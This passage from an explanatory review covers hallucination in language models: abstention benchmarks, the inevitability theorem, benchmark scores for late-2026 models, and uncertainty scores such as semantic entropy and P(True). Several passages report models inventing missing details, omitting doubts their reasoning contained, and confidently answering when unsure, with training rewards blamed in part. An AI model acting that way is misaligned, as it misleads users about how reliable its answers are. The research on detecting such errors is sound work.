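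He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, so that a few large penalties would not dominate. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, although its accuracy fell short of the 90% requested.

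### What the inevitability theorem proves

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method can eliminate hallucination. The paper defines truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input, and a language model as any computable function that always returns an output. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

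Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets:

1. List every model in a given class at every stage of training: h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List every possible input: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define f(s₀) as anything other than h₀'s output for s₀, f(s₁) as anything other than h₁'s output for s₁, and continue down the list.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input. If f(sᵢ) must instead differ from the outputs of all models up to number i, each model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. The argument also applies to any single model, because its stages of training form such a list.

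The function f in this proof is constructed only so that every model on the list fails on it, and it need not resemble anything a person would ask. Xu and colleagues name some realistic problems that are too hard for current models to compute in general, such as listing every string of length n made from two characters, which takes exponential time. But looking up a birthday is well within a model's computing ability, and they state that their theorem does not account for hallucinations on such problems.

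The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all answers, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this objection. Papers on detection, including the layer-wise work by Kim and colleagues, cite the theorem as motivation, but the bound from Kalai and colleagues is more relevant to everyday factual questions because it concerns how often a model errs.

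In discussing the theorem, Xu and colleagues also allow a model to refuse any number of questions, and note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their formal definition, though, counts any output other than f(s) as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They add that the theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside information about f, for example from a database.

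### Testing whether models abstain

Abstention is therefore a way out under both theories, provided that models recognise when to use it. *AbstentionBench* tests this on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. In one example, a user says that a vet prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark groups its questions into six kinds:

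- Answer unknown: nobody has an agreed answer, and further details would not help.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the accompanying text lacks a necessary detail, as with the name of the whaling treaty.
- Underspecified intent: the question does not make clear what the user wants.

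The developers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by taking existing problems and deleting everything before the final question. A word problem might then ask for a total without giving any of the quantities.

One study of 20 models measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Within the Llama 3.1 family, size made almost no difference from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Another language model judged which replies counted as abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

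Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention either stayed the same or fell.

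The models often invented the missing information. Their reasoning also contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones.

The developers suspect that rewarding only verifiably correct answers biases models towards definite replies. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about incentives. Evidence from Tülu 3, whose makers released a copy after each stage of post-training, supports this. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, then declined after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. A system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much increase in unnecessary refusals.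 But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are little evidence of how models in use at the end of 2026 behave.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis that tests both factual recall and the ability to abstain when a model doesn't know the answer. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

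On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

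A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that answered no questions would score 0%.

Leading models have improved considerably on both measures. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, and Artificial Analysis (2025) put the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than three times that. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy, at 57%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so these figures probably understate the gain in accuracy.

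Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

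Whether a model should answer more questions if it also makes more errors depends on the penalty for an error. The net score subtracts one point per error, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. With a penalty of nine points, Fable 5.2's 79 correct and 12 wrong answers per 100 questions would total −29. It would score higher by answering nothing, unless it abstained more when told of that penalty.

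## What can a model's probabilities and repeated answers reveal?

The simplest uncertainty scores reuse the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Suppose a user asks for the name of the 1937 whaling treaty and the model replies "Bald Eagle Act", with one token per word. For the first token, the model gave "Bald" and "Migratory" a probability of 1/2 each. After "Bald", it gave "Eagle" a probability of nearly 1. For the third token, it gave "Protection" a probability of 3/4 and "Act" 1/4, and the software happened to draw "Act".

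### Scores from a single answer

Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities of the N tokens in an answer, and let Hᵢ be the entropy of the model's whole distribution at position i. The common scores are:

| Score | Formula | "Bald Eagle Act" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N | 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.125 |
| Total surprisal | −Σ log₂ pᵢ | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 bits |
| Mean surprisal | Total surprisal / N | 1 bit |
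| Perplexity | 2 to the power of the mean surprisal | 2 |
| Mean token entropy | Σ Hᵢ / N | (1 + 0 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.60 bits |

A perplexity of 2 means that the average token was as hard to predict as a toss between two equally likely ones.

Every extra token can only lower the sequence probability, so a long answer tends to look less certain than a short one. Length normalisation removes this effect by dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues note that it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. The method assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested it in *Semantic Uncertainty* and found that it made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about passages whose answers vary in length, but none on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where most answers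 are a word or a short phrase. Normalising also discards length, which was the best predictor of hallucination for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth.

Surprisal depends on which token the software drew, while token entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible tokens. "Act" was an unlikely draw with a surprisal of 2 bits, but the entropy at that position is just 0.81 bits because the model gave "Protection" a much higher probability. The surprisal of "Act" is also twice that of "Bald", although "Bald" determines which law the answer names and "Act" only shortens the name.

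These scores can do well on simple questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 scores on short answers. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.710, mean token entropy 0.694 and sequence probability 0.676. Semantic entropy, which needs several answers to each question, had 0.699. On school arithmetic problems that the model had to answer without showing its working, 14 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.5.

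### Asking the model about its answer

A detector can also ask the model whether its answer is right. A stated confidence is a probability that the model gives in words or figures, such as "80%", when prompted for it either with the answer or in a follow-up question.

P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes its number from the model's token probabilities instead. Farquhar and colleagues used it as follows:

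1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Show the model the question, the ten answers and the one to be checked, and ask whether that answer is "(a) True" or "(b) False".
3. Use the probability that the model gives to "a" as its confidence.

Their prompt also contained up to 20 examples, each with the correct verdict. GPT-4 did not expose token probabilities at the time, so they asked it a similar yes-or-no question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies.

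How well P(True) and stated confidence work depends heavily on the model. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested P(True) on four sets of questions. Its AUROC was 0.44 to 0.47 with Llama-2-7B, slightly worse than guessing, but 0.65 to 0.84 with the newer and larger Mistral-Small-24B. Ou and colleagues found that both methods worked better for larger models of the same family, and better for Qwen3 than for Llama 3.2. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, stated confidence scored 0.577 and P(True) scored 0.650.

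### One meaning in several wordings

Token probabilities describe particular strings of words, but a reader usually cares about what an answer means. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three strings is 1.36 bits. If the first two count as one answer with a probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. (They give the same figures in natural logarithms, as 0.94 and 0.33.)

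The sequence probability has the same flaw. It gives "Paris" 0.5, which suggests that the model is just as likely to name another city, although nine in ten of its answers would name Paris. Length normalisation does not help, because it adjusts for the length of each answer, while the problem is that the probability is split among different phrasings of the same answer.

### How semantic entropy works

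Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about meaning rather than wording, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it in *Nature* a year later. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample: draw several answers to the same question. The *Nature* study used ten, at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities.
2. Group: put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
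3. Add up: give each group a probability, either by summing the probabilities of its answers or by counting them.
4. Take the entropy: compute −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c) over the groups c.

In step 2, the software must take the question into account when it judges entailment. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", but on its own it entails nothing because it isn't a statement.

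When step 3 uses probabilities, the software rescales them to add up to 1, because length-normalised probabilities can sum to more than 1. For instance, group totals of 1.2 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs only text and performed about as well in the *Nature* study.

Suppose a model answers the question about the treaty's name ten times. Six answers name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, three the Migratory Bird Conservation Act and one the correct agreement. By counting, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

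−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

If all ten answers had different wordings, the entropy over strings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whatever they meant.

Semantic entropy assigns one score to all the sampled answers to a question. In this example, the correct reply gets the same 1.30 bits as the nine wrong ones, so a system that declines to answer above 1 bit would withhold it too. The score can also be high for reasons other than error, such as an ambiguous question.

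Grouping is the weakest step. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise entailment and checked its decisions against their own on 300 answers. They matched 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even a correct entailment judgement can produce a false alarm. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the two in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

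### The results that established the method

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers to a question had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model had answered correctly and 3.89 when it had not. Using the number of meanings to predict whether an answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy raised this to 0.83. On CoQA, where the model could read a supporting passage, the number of meanings gave 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77. They marked an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer exceeded 0.3, a lenient test that affects every AUROC they compared.

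The *Nature* study covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues gave each model 400 test questions from each of five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer.

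Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive in very capable models.

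To test longer texts, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people with modest Wikipedia pages. Two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention, so the software split each biography into single claims. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim might answer and asked GPT-4 each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and this score separated them from the true ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

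### Errors that repeat

If a model answers ten times that Edison invented the light bulb, the answers form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Ten correct answers to another question also score 0, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the *Nature* study, Farquhar said the most dangerous failures are those in which a system is confident and systematic.

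*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. Its figures imply error rates on these questions of about 44% for Qwen3-8B on a Chinese set of factual questions and about 14% for ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated across samples stay as common or become more common as models get larger, while errors that vary between samples become much rarer. If that holds for newer models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. All four types of detector in the study struggled with repeated errors. But different models often repeat different errors, and adding evidence from a second model's hidden states improved detection in three model families.

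A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it has learned the right one. *HACK* (2025) selects questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then tests whether prompts with the same meaning can make it hallucinate. The model makes some of the resulting errors with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also finds confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly, and reports that existing remedies do little against them. These errors don't fit the idea behind uncertainty scores, which is that a model becomes uncertain when it lacks knowledge. They suggest that rewording a question might help a detector more than repeating it.

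### Fewer samples

With few samples, the counting version of semantic entropy is crude. Two answers can give only two values, 0 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they don't. Ciosek and colleagues replace the count with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about how a model's probability might be divided among meanings and updates it with each answer.

Suppose three meanings are possible and every division of probability among them is equally plausible at first. Two matching answers then give an expected entropy of 1.13 bits instead of 0, and ten give 0.68 bits. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so the method estimates it from 200 training questions.

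The estimate also uses the probability of each sampled string as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the model gave the string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, that meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, since other wordings can only add to it. The remaining meanings share at most 0.05, so the entropy must be small. One answer is therefore enough for a rough score. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

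Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets. On average, the Bayesian estimate needed 41% fewer samples to match the AUROC of the older versions of semantic entropy. With two samples per question, its AUROC averaged 0.749 over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.677 for counting. With five samples, the averages were closer, at 0.781 and 0.765. The Bayesian estimate therefore helps mostly when a system can draw only a few samples. Repeated errors remain a problem because even a more precise estimate of semantic entropy is low when the model always gives the same wrong answer.

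### Scores from before normalisation

Ma and colleagues try to separate good from bad answers when all samples agree. Their method, Semantic Energy, uses the raw scores that the output layer computes before turning them into probabilities. Adding 10 to every raw score in the earlier customer-service example would not change the probabilities, so they don't capture the overall level of the raw scores. Ma and colleagues argue that this level reflects how well training covered the subject.

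Semantic Energy samples and groups answers as before. For each answer, it averages the raw scores of the chosen tokens and reverses the sign. It then adds up the results within each group and divides by the total number of samples. Low energy indicates a reliable answer, so the method favours large groups whose tokens have high raw scores.

Semantic Energy improved on semantic entropy in all four combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.761 on the Chinese questions and from 0.696 to 0.748 on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, it rose from 0.774 to 0.802 on the Chinese questions and from 0.751 to 0.810 on TriviaQA. On questions where all answers agreed, semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.5, while Semantic Energy scored 0.59 to 0.67.

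Those last figures are better than guessing but too low to rely on. They also don't establish that the raw scores account for the improvement, because ordinary token probabilities can also differ between two sets of unanimous answers, and Ma and colleagues used only semantic entropy as a baseline. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly fix the overall level of the raw scores. Any link between that level and the model's knowledge has to be shown by experiment for each model.

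### Rephrased questions and better grouping

Semantic entropy uses repeated answers to one wording of a question, so it can miss errors that depend on the wording. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model write three paraphrases and sample eight answers to each. They discard paraphrases too close to the original or too far from it.

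They also change how the software groups the 24 answers. It first merges identical answers, then those whose vectors are very similar, and only then tests for entailment. A final step reconsiders borderline pairs and splits or merges groups if that makes them more coherent.

The comparison below shows what each change contributed, in AUROC, on questions that the models answered from memory:

| Version | SQuAD, Llama3-8B | SQuAD, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B |
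|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| With paraphrases only | 0.751 | 0.633 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| With new grouping only | 0.800 | 0.701 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| With both | 0.806 | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.887 |

Paraphrases alone helped slightly on TriviaQA and hurt on SQuAD. With the new grouping, they added about 0.05 to the AUROC for Qwen3-14B and almost nothing for Llama3-8B. When the SQuAD questions came with their passages, the new grouping raised the AUROC from 0.614 to 0.730 for Llama3-8B and from 0.533 to 0.706 for Qwen3-14B, and paraphrases then added nothing. The evidence for paraphrasing the question is therefore weaker than the evidence for grouping the answers more carefully.

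In these tests, P(True) beat ordinary semantic entropy on TriviaQA for both models, scoring 0.864 and 0.849. This is the opposite of the *Nature* result and fits the suggestion that P(True) would do better as models improved.

### The distribution of token entropies

The mean token entropy of an answer can hide a single very uncertain token among many easy ones, and that token may be the name or date that matters. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore combine the mean with the maximum. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) needs only one answer:

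CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

Across a reference set of answers, F(z) is the share of tokens with an entropy of z or less. The tokens in "Bald Eagle Act" have a mean entropy of 0.60 bits and a maximum of 1 bit. If 80% of the reference tokens had an entropy of at most 0.60 bits and 90% had at most 1 bit, the score would be √(0.8 × 0.9), or 0.85. The reference answers should ideally be free of hallucinations, but a version that uses all available answers without labels worked equally well.

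Researchers at JPMorganChase ran ten models, including four from OpenAI, on eight datasets. The unlabelled version of CES had an average rank of 6.29 against 16 other methods across all 80 combinations of model and dataset. The best method had an average rank of 6.16, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of this success seems to come from token entropy rather than the new formula. For Llama-3-8B, the eight AUROCs average 0.665 for CES, 0.660 for ordinary length-normalised entropy and 0.637 for semantic entropy. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding averages are 0.678, 0.674 and 0.578. Scoring one answer worked better than comparing several, the opposite of the *Nature* result. The two studies used different models, prompts and labels, and Villani and colleagues always took the most likely token when generating the answer to be scored. They also built the reference set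 from the same answers on which they tested the score, though the unlabelled version did not use the verdicts on those answers.

CES has two acknowledged weaknesses. It cannot detect errors that the model makes as confidently as correct answers, and it becomes unreliable for answers shorter than about ten tokens. Many factual answers, such as names and years, are that short.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations must be a principal category of error. They reasoned that a classifier trained on hidden states can learn to spot other kinds of error too, yet semantic entropy still beat it. But in tests by Villani and colleagues, a classifier of this type beat semantic entropy on seven of the eight datasets for Llama-3-8B, so the argument may not carry over to newer models.

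### Checking text against text

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, samples further answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support the original one, so it needs no probabilities. Unlike semantic entropy, it can score two answers to the same question differently. In the example of the treaty's name, each of the six answers that agree on the wrong name would have more support than the single correct answer, so the method would rate the wrong name as more reliable.

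A related system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a module that estimates each word's probability from its frequency in the original answer and the samples combined, counting words with very similar meanings as one. A name that appears in the original answer but in none of the samples gets a low probability and raises the score.

Methods that use only the text seem somewhat less accurate. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.650 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.699 for semantic entropy. Villani and colleagues found that CES beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of their tests.

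Two other methods that compare pairs of answers, Deg and EigV, ranked first overall in the study by Ou and colleagues. They measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding only whether they match. EigV is in effect a count of meanings that can take fractional values. It is 3 if the answers form three groups with nothing in common, and lower if the groups partly overlap. Sequence probability ranked next, ahead of all the remaining methods that sample repeatedly.

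### Combining several scores

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combine several scores in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, because the best score changes with the model and the dataset. They collect questions that the model answers reliably. For a new question, they calculate how unusual each of its scores would be among those questions. If 4 of 99 reliable questions score at least as high as the new one, the result is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05.

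The method flags a question if one score is extremely unusual or if several are moderately so. With four scores and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a single score has to fall to about 0.012, but 0.048 is enough if all four fall that low. Users can choose the false-alarm rate in advance, which AUROC does not let them do. However, the combined scores all measure disagreement among 20 sampled answers, so the method still misses errors that the model repeats across those answers.

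### Cost in model calls

Sampling ten extra answers takes roughly 11 times as much computation per question as generating one. In a University of Oxford article, Yarin Gal, senior author on the *Nature* study, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The table counts generations beyond the answer the user sees, using the settings of the studies described above.

| Method | Extra generations per question | Other requirements |
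|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy | 0 | Token probabilities |
| CES | 0 | Token probabilities, reference answers |
| Stated confidence | 0 or 1 | None |
| P(True) | 11 | Token probabilities, solved examples |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | Entailment checks |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | About 6 for similar accuracy | Token probabilities, entailment checks, training questions |
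| Semantic Reformulation Entropy | 24, plus the paraphrases | Entailment checks, text vectors |
| Combined scores | 20 | Entailment checks, reliable questions |

Entailment checks add computation beyond sampling the answers. Ten answers require 90 checks if they all differ in meaning, because each of the 45 pairs is compared in both directions, but only 18 if they all agree. Kuhn and colleagues ran the checks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the checks took little computation compared with the sampling. The *Nature* study used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, so each check required another call to a large model. Semantic entropy probes avoid both the sampling and the checks by predicting the entropy from a hidden state.

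Checking long texts takes far more computation. In the biography experiment, each claim required two calls to write the questions and 18 to answer them, or about 3,000 calls for the 150 claims.

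## Why do ambiguous questions mislead uncertainty scores?

Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty scores on clear questions with one right answer. If a model spreads its probability over several answers to such a question, it probably lacks the knowledge to pick the right one. But when a question has several valid answers, the same spread can appear even if the model has the relevant knowledge. A model can also put most of its probability on one answer when it should have responded with a clarifying question.

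### Three sources of uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates three sources of uncertainty because each calls for a different response. In the table, the question about factions comes from that study, and the other two illustrate the same way of rewriting a question.

| Question | Source of uncertainty | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| "Which side won the English Civil War?" | Model knowledge: the model may not know the one right answer | Abstain or look it up |
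| "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." | Output variability: "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" are both right | Give either answer |
| "Which side won that civil war?" | Input ambiguity: the user has not said which war | Ask which war |

Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, so more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself and remains even for a perfect model. A model that has no information about who won the war has epistemic uncertainty. If two factions are both valid answers, the uncertainty about which one it will name is aleatoric.

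Underspecified questions are harder to classify this way. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as aleatoric because even a perfectly trained model could not know which war the user meant. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) excludes them from its study of aleatoric uncertainty because the user can resolve the doubt by clarifying the question.

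### One question in three versions

To compare the three sources fairly, *Why Don't You Know?* uses three versions of each of 592 questions from the MAQA dataset (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024). Each original question has several correct answers. GPT-5 narrowed each question until only one of its answers fitted, and separately reworded the original to ask for any one answer. It then removed a key detail from the single-answer question to create the underspecified version.

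Graduate students checked every question, using web searches to verify the single answers. They edited 67 single-answer questions, 48 multi-answer questions and 218 underspecified ones. To make the underspecified questions, GPT-5 often removed so much that only "Who said that?" remained, or so little that the meaning was still clear. If the students rejected one version of a question, the researchers dropped all three versions, which left 539 matched triplets.

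Five models answered the questions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The researchers computed 16 uncertainty scores from token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, a combination of the two, or the model's stated confidence. GPT-5 graded the answers and matched a human grader on at least 98% of the responses checked for each question type. For underspecified questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct.

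The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It assumes that a system withholds its most uncertain answers first, and it tracks the accuracy of the answers that remain. With "area" meaning the area under that accuracy curve,

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 0 means the uncertainty score works no better than withholding answers at random, and a PRR of 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Suppose four answers, from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. Withholding none, one, two or three of them leaves accuracies of 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which average 0.667. With a perfect ranking, both wrong answers would be withheld first and the average would be 0.792. Random rejection averages 0.5. With these averages in place of areas, the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57.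 The AUROC for the same order is 0.75. The study withheld at most 75% of answers, since a system that withholds everything is useless.

The table shows PRRs averaged over the five models. The third column of figures mixes single-answer and underspecified questions. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the one being scored.

| Score | Knowledge gaps alone | Several valid answers | With underspecified questions | All three types |
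|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

All 16 scores did worse on average in each of the other settings than with knowledge gaps alone. With all three question types mixed, the best of them reached only 0.426. The drop looks smaller in AUROC. Semantic entropy averaged 0.791 for knowledge gaps alone, 0.716 with several valid answers and 0.738 with underspecified questions.

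The effect varied widely between models. When questions had several valid answers, the PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama-3.3-70B, which accounts for more than half of the average drop. It barely changed for Qwen-2.5-14B and rose from 0.611 to 0.640 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that smaller models may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, whereas larger models have learned several and divide their probability among them. If so, ambiguous questions will mislead uncertainty scores more as models learn more.

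An appendix tests two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with five scores that need only text. Every score again did worse in every harder setting:

- Stated confidence: for GPT-5.4, the PRR fell from 0.625 to 0.475 with several valid answers and 0.577 with underspecified questions. For GPT-5.6, it fell from 0.478 to 0.209 and 0.387.
- Number of distinct meanings: for GPT-5.6, the PRR fell from 0.340 to −0.029 with several valid answers, slightly worse than random rejection.

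### Two opposite failures

If a question has N equally likely valid answers and the model knows them all, each has a probability of 1/N and a surprisal of log N. That is 1 bit for the two factions, and 3 bits if a user asks for a desert animal and the model considers eight equally likely. Semantic entropy is also log N, because the answers differ in meaning. If a model guesses at random which of eight generals won a battle, its answers also score 3 bits, although seven in eight are wrong. Correct replies to ambiguous questions can therefore score as high as errors.

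Underspecified questions cause the opposite failure, uncertainty scores that are too low. A model asked which side won "that civil war" may assume every time that the user means the American one. Ten samples then all name the Union, and the semantic entropy is 0 bits. Token probabilities can also be high, either because the model has settled on one reading or because a generic answer fits several. As with errors that a model repeats, sampling more answers does not help.

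The scores partly reflected ambiguity. They tended to rate answers to underspecified questions as more certain than wrong answers to clear questions, but less certain than right ones. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and answered all 539 underspecified ones, so 95% of its errors in the mixed set came from ambiguity. Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.715 on that set. For Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence was the best of the 16 scores in this setting, which suggests that some models can partly detect an unclear question even when they answer it.

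Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification on 3.5% of the underspecified questions, Qwen-2.5-14B on 0.7% and the other three models on none. However, the prompt instructed models to give only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages clarifying questions. The rates may be higher in ordinary conversation.

### Why the answer distribution is not enough

Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why several valid answers cause trouble. They compare p, the model's distribution over distinct meanings, with p*, the true distribution over valid answers, and split the total uncertainty in two:

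−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The aleatoric part is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution p*. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log(p*/p), which is 0 when the model's distribution p matches p*.

If only one answer is right, H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic part is simply the surprisal of that answer. The model's entropy is then informative in both directions:

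- High entropy: suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The right answer has at most 0.6, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits.
- Low entropy: suppose a model gives some answer a probability of at least 0.95 on 80% of questions, and the right answer has an average surprisal of 0.2 bits over all questions. Whenever a confident answer is wrong, the right one has a surprisal of at least −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. At most 0.2/(0.8 × 4.32), or about 6%, of the confident answers can then be wrong, because more errors would push the average above 0.2 bits.

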